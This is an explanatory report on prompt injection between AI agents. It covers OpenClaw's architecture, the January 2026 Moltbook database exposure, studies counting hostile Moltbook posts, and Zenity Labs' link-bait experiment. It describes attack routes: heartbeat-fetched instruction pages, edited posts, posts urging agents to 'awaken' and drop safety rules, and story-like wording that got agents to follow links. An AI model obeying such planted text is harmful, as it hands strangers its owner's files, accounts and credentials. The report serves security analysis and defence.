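# Security risks when AI agents read what other AI agents write

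## How one agent's output becomes another agent's input

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it uses a tool, observes the result and continues. People give agents access to their mail, files, calendars and code. Agents have also begun to read material that other agents wrote, such as forum posts, messages, summaries, source code and installable packages. This is a security risk because an agent may follow instructions in text that its owner only wanted it to read. If the agent has the owner's passwords or can run commands on the owner's computer, whoever wrote the instructions gains some of that access.

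*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a scaffold and a harness. The model plans. The scaffold adds tools, memory and other services. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes of those actions into new input. Those outcomes include any text that an action fetched, so a stranger's forum post reaches the model by the same path as a calculator's answer.

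### What the model has in front of it

The context window is all the text a model is given to produce its next output, whatever the source. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps. Its documentation page *Context* lists what goes into the window: a system prompt (opening text that the software composes, with rules, a list of tools and the owner's standing files), the conversation so far, the results of tool calls, attachments, and summaries that have replaced older stretches of conversation. In the page's sample session, the system prompt runs to 38,412 characters, of which 23,901 come from files in the agent's workspace, a folder on the owner's disk, while the owner's latest message might add one line.

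The agent's owner is entitled to give it orders, but the writer of a web page found in a search is not. The model receives all the text as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), so it has to infer from the text itself which parts are orders.

Prompt injection exploits the use of one agent's output as another agent's input. A prompt injection is text that someone places in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. It is indirect when the text is in content that the agent reads for a task, so the attacker never has to address the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on purpose-built applications and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

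Developers label each stretch of text in a model's context window with a role, such as system, user or tool, and train the model to give some roles priority over others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that this can ever be completely secure. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from December 2025, describes such measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none internally. SQL injection is an older fault in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the contents of the field to the database separately. A language model has no such separate channel. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly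 as SQL injection.

There is also some evidence that models identify the role of a piece of text by how it sounds instead of by its label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes to read from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to text. Injected text that imitated a trusted role landed in the same region of the model's internal representations as text that really had that role. The degree of confusion, measured before the model generated any tokens, predicted whether an attack would work. If this holds generally, text written by agents is difficult to handle safely, because agents give each other work as instructions, and even an innocent request from another agent sounds like one from a user.

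How often prompt injection succeeds depends on the model and the attacker. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios, in which attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 2025 models). The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the figures exclude agents that obeyed openly. The same page gives success rates above 80% when human attackers adapt to state-of-the-art defences. Even a low success rate is a risk for an agent that reads all day, because at 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

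### OpenClaw's channels, files, timer and skills

The central process of an OpenClaw installation is the Gateway, which runs continuously, manages sessions and routes incoming events to the agents' workspaces. It joins services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Discord into a single inbox and outbox. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports more than twenty such services. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompts that copy themselves between agents, reports more than fifty, and over 40,000 active installations. Connecting agents to these services means that orders to a machine now arrive through channels people designed for talking to each other, which *ASTELD* (2026) treats as a security matter in its own right.

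OpenClaw restricts who can give those orders. Under the defaults in OpenClaw's *Security*, most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. These defaults do not limit what the agent reads, however, and OpenClaw's developers concede that web pages, emails and attachments can carry hostile instructions even when only the owner can message the agent.

At the start of every session, OpenClaw pastes its workspace files into the system prompt. AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, SOUL.md the agent's persona and limits, TOOLS.md notes on tools, and USER.md a profile of the owner. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that the agent does not choose to read SOUL.md, since the text is already there when the model starts. Zhang and colleagues describe an implied ranking, with the workspace files at the top, skills in the middle and memory notes at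 the bottom. In the March 2026 version they examined, nothing enforced the ranking, and the software loaded all the files without checking for tampering.

OpenClaw also starts agent turns on a timer, every 30 minutes by default or every hour with some kinds of login. These turns are called heartbeats. The standard prompt in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* instructs the agent to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. An owner might use that file to have the agent check an inbox or a forum, so the agent takes in new outside text at hours when nobody is watching. HEARTBEAT.md is an ordinary file, and the agent can rewrite it on request. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that investigated OpenClaw in February, highlighted that the agent decides and acts across its users' systems without continuous human oversight.

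Skills are installable packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that extend what an agent can do. ClawHub, the public marketplace for skills, had more than 40,000 entries by April 2026, according to *ASTELD*. To save space, the system prompt includes only each skill's name, description and location, and the agent opens the full instructions when a task seems to need them, as OpenClaw's *System prompt* explains.

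### The routes between agents

All of this machinery can deliver text that another agent wrote.

| Route | How the text enters the reader's window | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts | The agent opens a forum or feed, during a task or on a heartbeat, and the post comes back as a tool result | Until the software prunes or summarises the session |
| Private messages | A chat service delivers the message, or another agent on the same Gateway writes into the session | Until the software summarises the session |
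| Handoffs | One agent passes a task to another, or a helper agent reports its result back | For the session, and beyond it in whatever the receiving agent does |
| Skills and packages | The agent opens a skill's instructions, or runs a package's code | Until someone removes the skill or package |
| Shared storage | The agent reads a file, document or code repository to which another agent can write | Until someone changes or deletes the file |
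| Memory | The agent reloads notes from earlier sessions | Across sessions |

Public posts get most of the attention, largely because of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in early 2026. Agents there constantly read and answer one another, and *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) argues that this makes the risk structural, since one malicious post can pass from reader to reader. Messages inside a single installation are easier to overlook. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, any agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox (an environment that restricts its access to files, networks and programs) can list, read, search and message the sessions of every other agent on the same Gateway. The developers consider this correct because they intend each Gateway for one owner or a team whose members trust each other.

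The table includes memory, even though the agent is reading its own notes, because those notes often restate something it read elsewhere. An agent that saves a stranger's claim on Monday can read it on Thursday as its own record. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) similarly warns that injected content can outlast one conversation and affect later behaviour in other channels and towards other users.

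### A library booking passes through three agents

Suppose a reading group uses three agents. Agent A follows local news, agent B plans the group's meetings, and agent C can edit the shared calendar and message the members. Someone posts on a neighbourhood forum: "I heard the library might close early on Friday. Anyone with a booking should probably move it to Thursday."

Agent A reads the post and writes a summary: "The library closes early on Friday. Move Friday bookings to Thursday." Agent A has left out the account name, so anyone who sees only the summary can't find out whether the account's owner works at the library. It has also left out "I heard" and "might", so a stranger's suggestion to the public now reads as a fact followed by an order.

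Agent B reads the summary, finds that the group meets on Friday evening, and asks agent C to move the meeting to Thursday at six and notify everyone. B's request doesn't mention the forum or the early closing, so C has no claim about opening hours to check against the library's website.

Agent C confirms that the request came from B, which the group allows to make such requests, and moves the meeting. C's check was sensible, but it established only who sent the last message. The text that led to B's request came from an account that nobody in the group knows, and nothing in C's context window shows this. A member who later looks into the change will find C's edit in the calendar and may find B's request.

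No attacker was involved here, and each agent did roughly what a helpful assistant would do. The same behavior would hide the origin of an attacker's instruction without extra effort by the attacker.

OpenClaw's developers recommend an arrangement similar to A and B, in which a reader agent with no tools summarises untrusted content and passes the summary to the main agent. Because the reader has no tools, an instruction in the post cannot make it run a command. The drawback is that the summary can lose its warning label. OpenClaw marks outside content as untrusted, but a summary is new text, and the main agent has no information about its source unless the reader or the software around it passes that on. The developers advise owners to list which agents may hand work to the main one, because an empty list lets any agent hand work to any other.

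Whether anyone can repair such a chain depends on who runs the agents. The reading group runs all three of its agents, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call singular governance, so it could require A to attach a link and the author's name to every summary. When several organisations put agents into a shared environment, they can agree on such a rule, but none can impose it alone. The open internet has no central authority to set one.

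### How far the software supply chain is a guide

Software engineers have long dealt with supply-chain risk. Anyone who installs a program trusts the people who wrote the packages it depends on, usually without knowing who they are. Agents inherit trust in much the same way. C relied on B, B relied on A, and A accepted a forum post without checking it. The comparison is almost literal for skills, which agents install as packages. Zhang and colleagues report that anyone could publish on ClawHub subject to an automated malware scan, with no mandatory code review, and that an installed package ran with the full privileges of the agent that installed it.

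The comparison with software packages works less well for plain text. A package must be installed before it can do anything, and installation normally leaves a record of its name and version number. A post can work as an instruction as soon as an agent reads it, so the owner has no chance to refuse installation and nothing to uninstall afterwards. Even a skill, which somebody does install, fits the comparison only partly. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) observes that skills contain behavioral guidance as well as code, so a scanner that looks for malicious code will miss some of what a skill can do.

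Paraphrasing also makes it harder to check whether text has been altered. Engineers check that nobody has altered a package by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the exact contents. OpenClaw includes a hash with each skill in the system prompt so that the model rereads the skill after a change. But agents summarise and reword text as they pass it along, and the reworded text has a different hash, which nobody can match to the original. Even a matching hash shows only that the text is unchanged, and its author may have meant harm from the first version.

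### Confidentiality, integrity and the confused deputy

Confidentiality is lost when someone reads information they have no right to read, and integrity is lost when someone alters data or a system's behaviour without the right to do so. One fault can cause both. Tran describes a fault in Moltbook that exposed access tokens, which would have let an attacker read an agent's data and edit or delete posts in its name.

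A leaked message harms the people it concerns, though, while an altered post can misdirect every agent that later reads it. If the library in the example stayed open on Friday after all, the group's calendar is wrong even though nothing private leaked. One problem can also lead to the other, as when an agent follows a planted instruction to forward its owner's files.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. If the forum post had been a prank, agent C would have been the deputy, because the prankster would have relied on C's access to the calendar without having any of their own. In Tran's more serious version, the attacker may gain access to whatever the agent can reach, including the inbox, calendar, files and connected services. The NCSC recommends thinking of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem,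 and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

In ordinary software, programmers can make the deputy check on whose behalf it is acting and use only that party's permissions. According to The Record, the agency believes these traditional fixes do not carry over to language models. One reason may be that, as in the library booking, C's context window no longer shows whose wishes it is carrying out by the time it acts.

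OpenClaw's developers advise owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to assume throughout that someone can manipulate the model. They call the safety rules in the system prompt "advisory, not enforcement" and rely on tool permissions, approvals and sandboxes, which operate outside the model, to enforce limits. They count a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability in OpenClaw only if it gets past one of those controls. The position is coherent, but it leaves much of the protection for the owner to set up. By default, a single owner's agent can run commands on the host machine without asking for approval, and the sandbox is off.

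## The Moltbook database exposure of January 2026

Moltbook is a forum where AI agents write the posts and people are only supposed to watch. Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. It works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts and comment and vote on each other's posts, and the votes count toward a score called karma. Within four days of the launch, a security company and an independent hacker had each found that anyone on the internet could read Moltbook's database and take over its agents' accounts. The company also found that it could rewrite the posts.

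### How agents joined and posted

Owners added an agent to Moltbook by sending it a link to a skill file on the site and telling it to follow the instructions there. Willison (2026) examined the file two days after the launch in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The file's instructions were to download several more files into the agent's skills folder and then register an account.

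According to Moltbook's published skill file, registration gave the agent a secret token, a claim link and a verification code. The agent passed the link to its owner, who activated the account by posting a message on X to prove ownership. To publish, the agent's software sent Moltbook a title, a text and the name of a community, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). The token accompanied each request and identified the agent, so anyone else who held it could write as that agent.

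The skill file also contained an instruction for the agent to add an entry to the file it follows on each heartbeat. Under that entry, if at least four hours had passed since the last visit, the agent was to fetch a page of instructions from Moltbook's site and follow them. Whoever controlled that page could send orders to every agent that had kept the entry. On 30 January, a day before the disclosures, Willison wrote that users had to hope the site's owner would never act against them and the site would never be compromised.

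### A public key and a missing rule

Schlicht said publicly that he had not written any of Moltbook's code. He had described what he wanted, and an AI system had built it, a practice known as vibe coding. The site stored its data in Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets code in a visitor's browser query them directly.

Supabase gives each project a publishable key, which anyone can find in the code that visitors' browsers download. This is normally harmless because the key only identifies the project a request is for. Row-level security should protect the data, through database rules that set which rows a requester may read and which they may change.

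Suppose a small forum has two agents, Ana's Heron and Ben's Otter. Its database stores the agents' secret tokens in one table and their posts in another. Under the forum's rules, owners can see and change only their own agents' tokens. Everyone can read posts, but only the owner of the agent that wrote a post can change it.

| Invented row | A stranger with the public key, no rules | The same stranger, with rules | Ana, logged in, with rules |
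|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's token | Can read and change | No access | Can read and change |
| Otter's token | Can read and change | No access | No access |
| Heron's post about tide times | Can read and change | Can read | Can read and change |
| Otter's post about bus fares | Can read and change | Can read | Can read |

The public key is the same in both of the stranger's columns. Hiding it would have been the wrong fix because the browser needs it. Reading and writing also need separate rules. Forum posts are meant to be public, so a developer who considers only whether strangers should see them will leave them open and may never check whether strangers can edit them.

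Moltbook's database had no such rules in force. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, says that the company's researchers found the key within minutes while browsing the site as ordinary users. They then requested a few agents' names and tokens from the database without logging in. If the rules had been working, the database would have returned an empty list or refused the request. Instead, it returned the tokens, including those of the site's most popular agents. Its error messages also hinted at the names of other tables, which Wiz used to map the whole database and count about 4.75 million exposed records.

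The hacker, Jameson O'Reilly, estimated that two database commands would have protected the tokens. He told 404 Media, in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, that vibe coders like Supabase because its graphical interface lets them avoid typing such commands. That would help explain why the rules were missing. Gal Nagli of Wiz said in Nolan (2026), *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that no human had touched the code and nobody had done any security work on the database. But AI-written code may not be the only cause, since O'Reilly said that experienced developers have always overlooked flaws like those he found in OpenClaw and its skill marketplace.

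### What the tables held

Wiz reported the contents table by table, along with the time at which Moltbook closed each one.

| Table | Contents | Amount | Closed (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Secret tokens, claim tokens and verification codes | About 1.5 million agents | 31 January, 23:29 |
| Owners | Email addresses, X handles and names | More than 17,000 people | 31 January, 23:29 |
| Private messages | Conversations between agents | 4,060 conversations | 1 February, 00:13 |
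| Early-access list | Email addresses of people waiting for a product for developers | 29,631 addresses | 1 February, 01:00 |

The published counts of exposed email addresses are inconsistent. Wiz's headline figure is 35,000, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* gives 30,000, but the owners and the early-access list together total more than 46,600. Wiz doesn't explain the gap. Some people may have been on both lists, or some owners may have had no address on file. The table-by-table figures are safer to use, but 17,000 is a count of owners and may overstate how many of their addresses were exposed.

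The smallest table, which held private messages, may have contained the most expensive secrets. Moltbook stored the messages without encryption, and in some of them agents had given each other keys for outside services, including OpenAI keys in plain text. A stranger who found one of the OpenAI keys could have run up charges on its owner's account without breaching OpenAI's own security. Moltbook could replace its own tokens after the leak, but it could not cancel another company's keys. Only the account holders could do that, and they first had to learn that their agents had shared the keys.

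### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

There were on average about 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded that the "revolutionary AI social network was largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio shows that the public count was a poor measure of how many independent agents were taking part, but it is weaker evidence that people were operating fleets of bots.

Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow each X account to claim one agent, according to an unofficial copy dated January. If the copy is genuine and Moltbook enforced the limit, 17,000 owners could not have claimed much more than 17,000 agents, around 1% of the total. The rest would be unclaimed registrations. Nagli had made many of these himself. He wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single OpenClaw agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, a Russian news report from the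 days after the launch. Without those accounts, which would be about a third of all the agents Wiz counted, the ratio of agents to owners falls to roughly 59 to 1.

Moltbook did not limit how fast accounts could be registered and could not tell an agent from a person running a script, so it had far fewer active agents than registered ones. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The site claimed roughly 2.8 million registered agents by the time of its sale, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

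For an agent that reads the forum, how easy it was to create accounts matters more than the exact ratio. On Moltbook in January, one person with a script could have created many accounts and used them to repeat or vote for a claim. An agent reading the forum might reasonably have given that claim more credit because so many others seemed to support it.

### Two discoveries and four repairs

O'Reilly had been in touch with Schlicht before he found the open database. He had used a different flaw to get Grok, xAI's chatbot, to sign up for a Moltbook account, and he offered to help fix the flaw. O'Reilly told 404 Media that Schlicht said he would "just give everything to AI" and asked him to send what he had. O'Reilly sent instructions for the AI to follow. He found the exposed tokens during the next day, in which he received no further reply. 404 Media published his findings on 31 January and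 reported that the database had since been closed and that Schlicht had asked O'Reilly for help securing the site.

Wiz found the fault independently and credits O'Reilly in its report. It is unclear who found it first, because 404 Media does not give the hour of O'Reilly's discovery. In *Agents run amok*, an analysis for the identity company Okta, Kirk (2026) says only that Moltbook fixed the fault after at least two parties reported it.

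Wiz kept a log of the repairs. It first wrote to Schlicht on X at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and reported the missing rules at 22:06. At 23:29 Moltbook secured the tables of agents, owners and site administrators. At 00:13 on 1 February it secured private messages, notifications, votes and follows. At 00:31 Wiz noticed that posts could still be changed, and Moltbook fixed this at 00:44. At 00:50 Wiz found more exposed tables, including the early-access list, and Moltbook had secured them by 01:00.

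The repair took just under three hours from the first report, which is fast for a weekend night and a site of this size. It took four rounds because Moltbook closed only the tables Wiz had named, and each round turned up something more. Closing a table does not affect copies already made, so the stolen tokens would have kept working until Moltbook replaced them. According to TechRadar, it did so after taking the site offline for a time.

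### Why changing posts mattered more than reading secrets

For 75 minutes after the first repair, a stranger could no longer read the agents' tokens but could still rewrite any post on the site. Wiz tested this by replacing the title and text of an existing post with a notice about its disclosure. (Moltbook then blocked changes before Wiz could put the original text back, and deleted the post some hours later.)

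A post can change after someone has checked it, which puts any agent that reads it later at risk. Suppose an owner sees a popular post at noon about backing up an agent's notes, finds the advice sound and tells the agent to follow it that evening. At three o'clock, a stranger replaces the text with instructions to send the notes to an outside address. When the agent opens the post at six, the link, author and votes are unchanged. Software engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Checks by a moderator or an automatic scanner can fail just as easily as the owner's, unless they are repeated at the moment the agent reads the post.

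Stolen tokens also threatened readers, because an attacker could have used one to write new posts in the name of a well-known agent. O'Reilly noted that the database held the token of an agent belonging to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI with 1.9 million followers on X, and imagined fake investment schemes going out under his name. The leak was therefore also an integrity problem, and Wiz's contrast between leaking data and changing it is a little too simple. Still, a new post starts with no votes and has to pass whatever checks readers apply to new posts, while an edited old post keeps its votes and avoids those checks. Editing also needs no token, so replacing every token on the site would not have stopped it.

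The heartbeat made this worse, because an agent on a four-hour timer has no particular reason to remember a post's earlier wording, whereas a person might notice that a familiar post reads oddly. The heartbeat also fetched a page of instructions that agents had orders to obey, which would have been an even better target than any post. Wiz demonstrated that it could change posts but does not report that it could change that page.

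Kirk considers the database fault a side issue next to the wider risk of prompt injection, and cites an agent that said on Moltbook that it had access to its owner's calendar and smart-home controls. He is right that this risk existed before the fault and remained after the repair, because an attacker could always write a hostile post from an ordinary account. The fault also let an attacker put hostile text where readers already trusted what they read. The harm would depend on what the agent could access and whether it obeyed, and the posts provide some evidence about this.

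### What outsiders are known to have done

Two tests on the live site have been reported. Wiz read tokens and private messages and altered one post, and says it has deleted the data it collected. 404 Media looked at the exposed list of tokens and, with O'Reilly's permission, used what it had learned to update his Moltbook account. Together, the tests showed that strangers could read secrets, take over an account and rewrite a post. Neither report identifies anyone who did so maliciously.

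A later report, The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, says that people exploited the site's weaknesses to stage some of its most viral posts, including one in which an agent seemed to call on others to develop a secret language. That may well be true, but it does not show that they used the database. A person could pose as an agent by registering an account and sending a post with a script, and most people who wanted to fool the public would have needed nothing more difficult.

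The lack of reported misuse is only mildly reassuring. The database may have been open from the launch until the repairs, up to four days, while the site was famous and the key was publicly visible. A post written with a stolen token would look the same to readers as a post by the real agent. Finding altered posts now would require server logs or earlier copies of the text, and neither Wiz nor 404 Media mentions such a search. Wiz says the exposure raises questions about all the posts, votes and karma scores from the period.

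### Moltbook under Meta

Meta announced its purchase of Moltbook on 10 March 2026. It did not disclose the price, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026), and it brought Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr into Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI research division.

New terms of service followed within days. The January terms made agents responsible for what they posted and required their owners to monitor them. The March version makes users fully responsible for what their agents do, as Digital Today reported, and restricts the site to people aged 13 and over. An owner whose agent obeyed an altered post would therefore seem to be responsible for the result, even if the site had let a stranger alter the post. According to an X post quoted in *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (Tsai, 2026), Moltbook also cancelled every agent's token again and required a human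 to verify the agent before it could get a new one. If so, tokens from January no longer work.

Exame found that by October, claiming an agent required a confirmed email address as well as a post on X. Moltbook listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000, or 7.3%, had a verified human owner. Before accepting a post, Moltbook could also set a reverse captcha, a puzzle meant to be easy for a language model and hard for a person. The puzzle makes it more likely that software sent the post, but a person can still decide what the software writes, or have a model solve the puzzle and then post their own text.

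Two other changes could make a repeat of the January fault worse. Moltbook's documentation now recommends that agents check in every 30 minutes, whereas the launch version of the skill file told them to wait at least four hours, so an altered post could reach its readers much sooner. Posting has also become more concentrated. In Exame's sample, the ten busiest accounts wrote 6% of the posts during the viral phase and 52% of those between June and September. In January, an attacker would have had to guess which of the stolen accounts anyone read, but now the tokens for ten accounts would give an attacker control of the accounts that write about half of the site's posts.

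## What agents posted on Moltbook, and which agents acted on it

In Moltbook's first weeks, several researchers copied its public posts and counted those that looked like attacks. Their headline rates range from 2.6% to more than 18%, but don't measure how often agents obeyed the posts. The best evidence on that comes from a security company that posted harmless bait and logged the visits.

### Four counts of hostile text

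Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report*, made the earliest count of Moltbook posts with embedded instructions aimed at any agent that read them. They found 506 (2.6%) among 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January. One account wrote 60 of these, nearly all identical, asking readers for upvotes and a follow. These are minor requests, but an agent that obeys them may also obey more harmful instructions. The appendix explains how Riegler and Gautam measured sentiment and spam, but not how they identified injections.

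Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, used a later and larger copy of the same archive, with 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days. Their detector searched for patterns of words and flagged 15,915 attacks. They reported this as about 4% of all content, though 3.3% is closer if each attack was a separate post or comment. They classed 61.5% of the attacks as API injection, 31.9% as social engineering, such as posts urging agents to "awaken" and drop their safety rules, and only 3.7% as prompt injection. An API is the interface software uses to send requests to a site, such as a vote.

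*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports the highest rate of harmful posts. The company used a language model to sort 228,684 posts and found that 18.28% were toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were manipulative (12.88% of all posts), a category that includes fear appeals, love-bombing and anti-human rhetoric. Malicious posts made up 1.48% of the total, or 3,378 posts. Staff checked about 400 posts by hand, disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and warn that the model may label too many posts as manipulative. The 1.48% figure is more reliable because a security expert reviewed the posts that the model had flagged as malicious.

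10a Labs also divides the small malicious group within the 18.28% into 74 classes of behaviour. These include attempts to collect credentials, commands for the owner's machine, advice to send traffic through a stranger's server, and attempts to get agents to install untrusted skills.

*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a master's project at the National College of Ireland, gives two more injection rates. The first is 18.85%, for 4,209 injections among 47,735 posts and comments, but the correct figure is 8.8%. No other total in the paper yields 18.85%. The second rate, 10.07%, is correct for 13,799 injections among 137,014 items.

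The corrected rate rose slightly as the collection grew. This undermines Keane's main methodological argument, that the rate fell because one busy account had distorted the first sample. His figures for that account are also inconsistent. He attributes 1,137 injections to it in the first collection but only 3.1% of the injections in the second, or about 430, even though he describes the second collection as an expansion of the first.

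| Study | Material | Period in 2026 | What the authors counted | Method | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | 28–31 January | Posts with instructions aimed at agents | Not stated | 2.6% |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | 28 January–5 February | Seven types of attack | Word patterns | 3.3% (stated as about 4%) |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | 28 January–13 February | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | Language model, partly checked by people | 18.28% |
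| Keane, larger collection | 66,419 posts and 70,595 comments | From February | Seven types of injection, including marketing | Keywords, adjusted after a review of 500 items | 10.07% |

### Why the rates can't be set side by side

One repeated post asked for upvotes and included the command for casting them. Riegler and Gautam counted it as prompt injection. The detector in *Agents in the Wild* probably classified posts like it as API injection. 10a Labs' model could have labeled it manipulative or malicious, depending on how it interpreted the command, and Keane's keywords might have flagged it as an instruction or missed it.

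The shared archive allows a rough check on this. Riegler and Gautam found 506 prompt injections in three days of posts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found about 590 in nine days of posts and comments, a far larger body of text. Attackers may have lost interest, but the second team more likely put most of the same material in another category. This affects their best-known finding, that social engineering is far more common than prompt injection. They counted API injection separately, but a command that a stranger plants in a post for agents to execute is prompt injection in the ordinary sense. Counting API injection as prompt injection reverses the order, with prompt injection at 65.2% of attacks and social engineering at 31.9%.

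The studies also calculate the percentage of attacks from different totals. Two of them count only posts, and two include comments. Spam distorts all of these figures, because harmless junk lowers the percentage without reducing the number of attacks. 10a Labs found spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute.

The chance that an agent will encounter an attack is more useful to its owner than any of these rates. Moltbook instructed agents to fetch the 15 newest posts when they checked the feed. If the 1.48% of posts that were malicious had been spread evenly, about one fetch in five would have included at least one. The actual share would vary from hour to hour because the spread was uneven, but an agent that checked the feed all day would probably encounter several malicious posts.

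### High scores and agreeable replies

Zhang, Mei and colleagues report that attack posts averaged a score of 309.3, about six times the 51.3 average for other posts, and conclude that the platform rewarded attacks. Much of that gap comes from a few very high scores. The four highest-scoring attack posts have a combined score of nearly 2.8 million, and all attack posts together would total only about 4.9 million even if all 15,915 attacks were posts.

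Those four scores may be inflated. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the archive. Another popular post described a fault in the voting system and supplied code for sending many votes at once. *Agents in the Wild* gives this post as its example of prompt injection, though it is closer to a bug report with an exploit attached. High scores are therefore poor evidence that agents liked a post, but they could still do harm, because an agent that sorts posts by popularity will see the inflated ones first.

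Replies are slightly better evidence of what readers did. In the same study, 4.9% of responses to attacks were compliant, 7.5% were warnings or reports, and 17.0% discussed the attack as a philosophical proposition. But an agent can write that it agrees and then do nothing, or follow an attack's instructions without replying.

### Keys and passwords in public posts

Some posts contained strings that looked like secrets. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days. It reports leaked API keys and JSON web tokens, which a site issues at login and then accepts as proof of identity. It also reports 12,470 Ethereum addresses, of which 3,529 (28%) had confirmed transaction histories.

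That confirmation applies to the cryptocurrency addresses, not the keys and tokens. An Ethereum address is roughly like an account number. Its owner can publish it safely, and anyone can look up its transactions on the public ledger. A transaction history therefore shows that somebody used the address, but not that a secret leaked or that a stranger could spend the money.

Two other teams searched for the secrets themselves by format. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found 572 strings that matched the patterns of API keys, one of them in Anthropic's format. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, searched for OpenAI-style keys, likely passwords and seed phrases, which are lists of words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet. They found all three but caution that automatic detection misses some secrets and flags some strings that aren't secrets. A string in the right format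 might be a working key, a cancelled one, or an example that a model made up. Testing it would show whether it works, but would mean using someone else's account.

An apparent leak can also be bait. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that complained that its owner abused it and offered the owner's Ethereum key in revenge. The account's other threads told readers to create a skill that would transfer cryptocurrency. Some agents posted warnings underneath. Zenity Labs did not verify that the attack succeeded. An automatic search for leaked keys could easily have counted the offer as a real leak.

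### Zenity's tracked link

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security software for agents, then ran its own harmless attack. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how the researchers wrote posts meant to get agents to follow a link to a website the researchers controlled. The website only recorded the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

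The researchers' first handwritten post drew five upvotes, a few comments and some visits. When they posted it again, Moltbook suspended the account for duplication. A reworded version got no votes or comments, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the wording was worse or fewer agents were looking.

So the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They saved a copy of Moltbook's feed of new posts, replaced one post with a version they wanted to test, and had their own agents read the copy. This let them vary that post's wording while keeping the surrounding posts the same. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models.

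The agents mostly ignored posts that used simple prompt injection, and skipped or downvoted ones that looked like spam. Non-English posts did worse than English ones. The successful posts told a story, such as one about an audit of an agent system and its findings, and often ended with an open question. Mentioning skills, heartbeats or agent configuration also helped, perhaps because those words were already in the agents' context windows. Filters that look only for crude commands would probably miss the most successful posts, which would have read like ordinary forum chatter.

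On the live site, Zenity Labs' main difficulty was getting its posts seen. A post stayed among the newest for roughly five to ten minutes, while agents checked in every 30 minutes by default, so at most about a third of them would see any one post. Zenity Labs opened several accounts, generated varied posts from templates and had its accounts upvote each other. One post received 35 upvotes, including 14 from Zenity's own accounts.

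In less than a week, the website logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. Zenity's company page gives lower figures for what seems to be the same campaign, over 1,400 requests from over 900 addresses, and the conclusion of the longer report mentions only "hundreds" of agents. Zenity does not explain the difference. The ratio of visits to addresses is nearly the same in both sets of figures, so they may come from the same log at different times. The country list is consistent with either total, because the 14 countries it names account for 828 addresses and the unnamed countries could account for the rest. The safest estimate is that about a thousand addresses responded.

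### What a visit proves

Zenity Labs counts each visit as an agent that read a post and decided to follow the link, but the log shows only that something at an address requested the website. One agent can appear twice if its internet provider changes its address, and several agents in one office can share an address. People can also follow links, as can search engines and research programs, which were copying Moltbook in bulk at about that time. Zenity Labs says it recorded only agents that had followed links in its posts, but does not explain how it told them apart from other visitors. Agents in the laboratory responded to similar posts, so it is reasonable to think that many of the visitors were agents.

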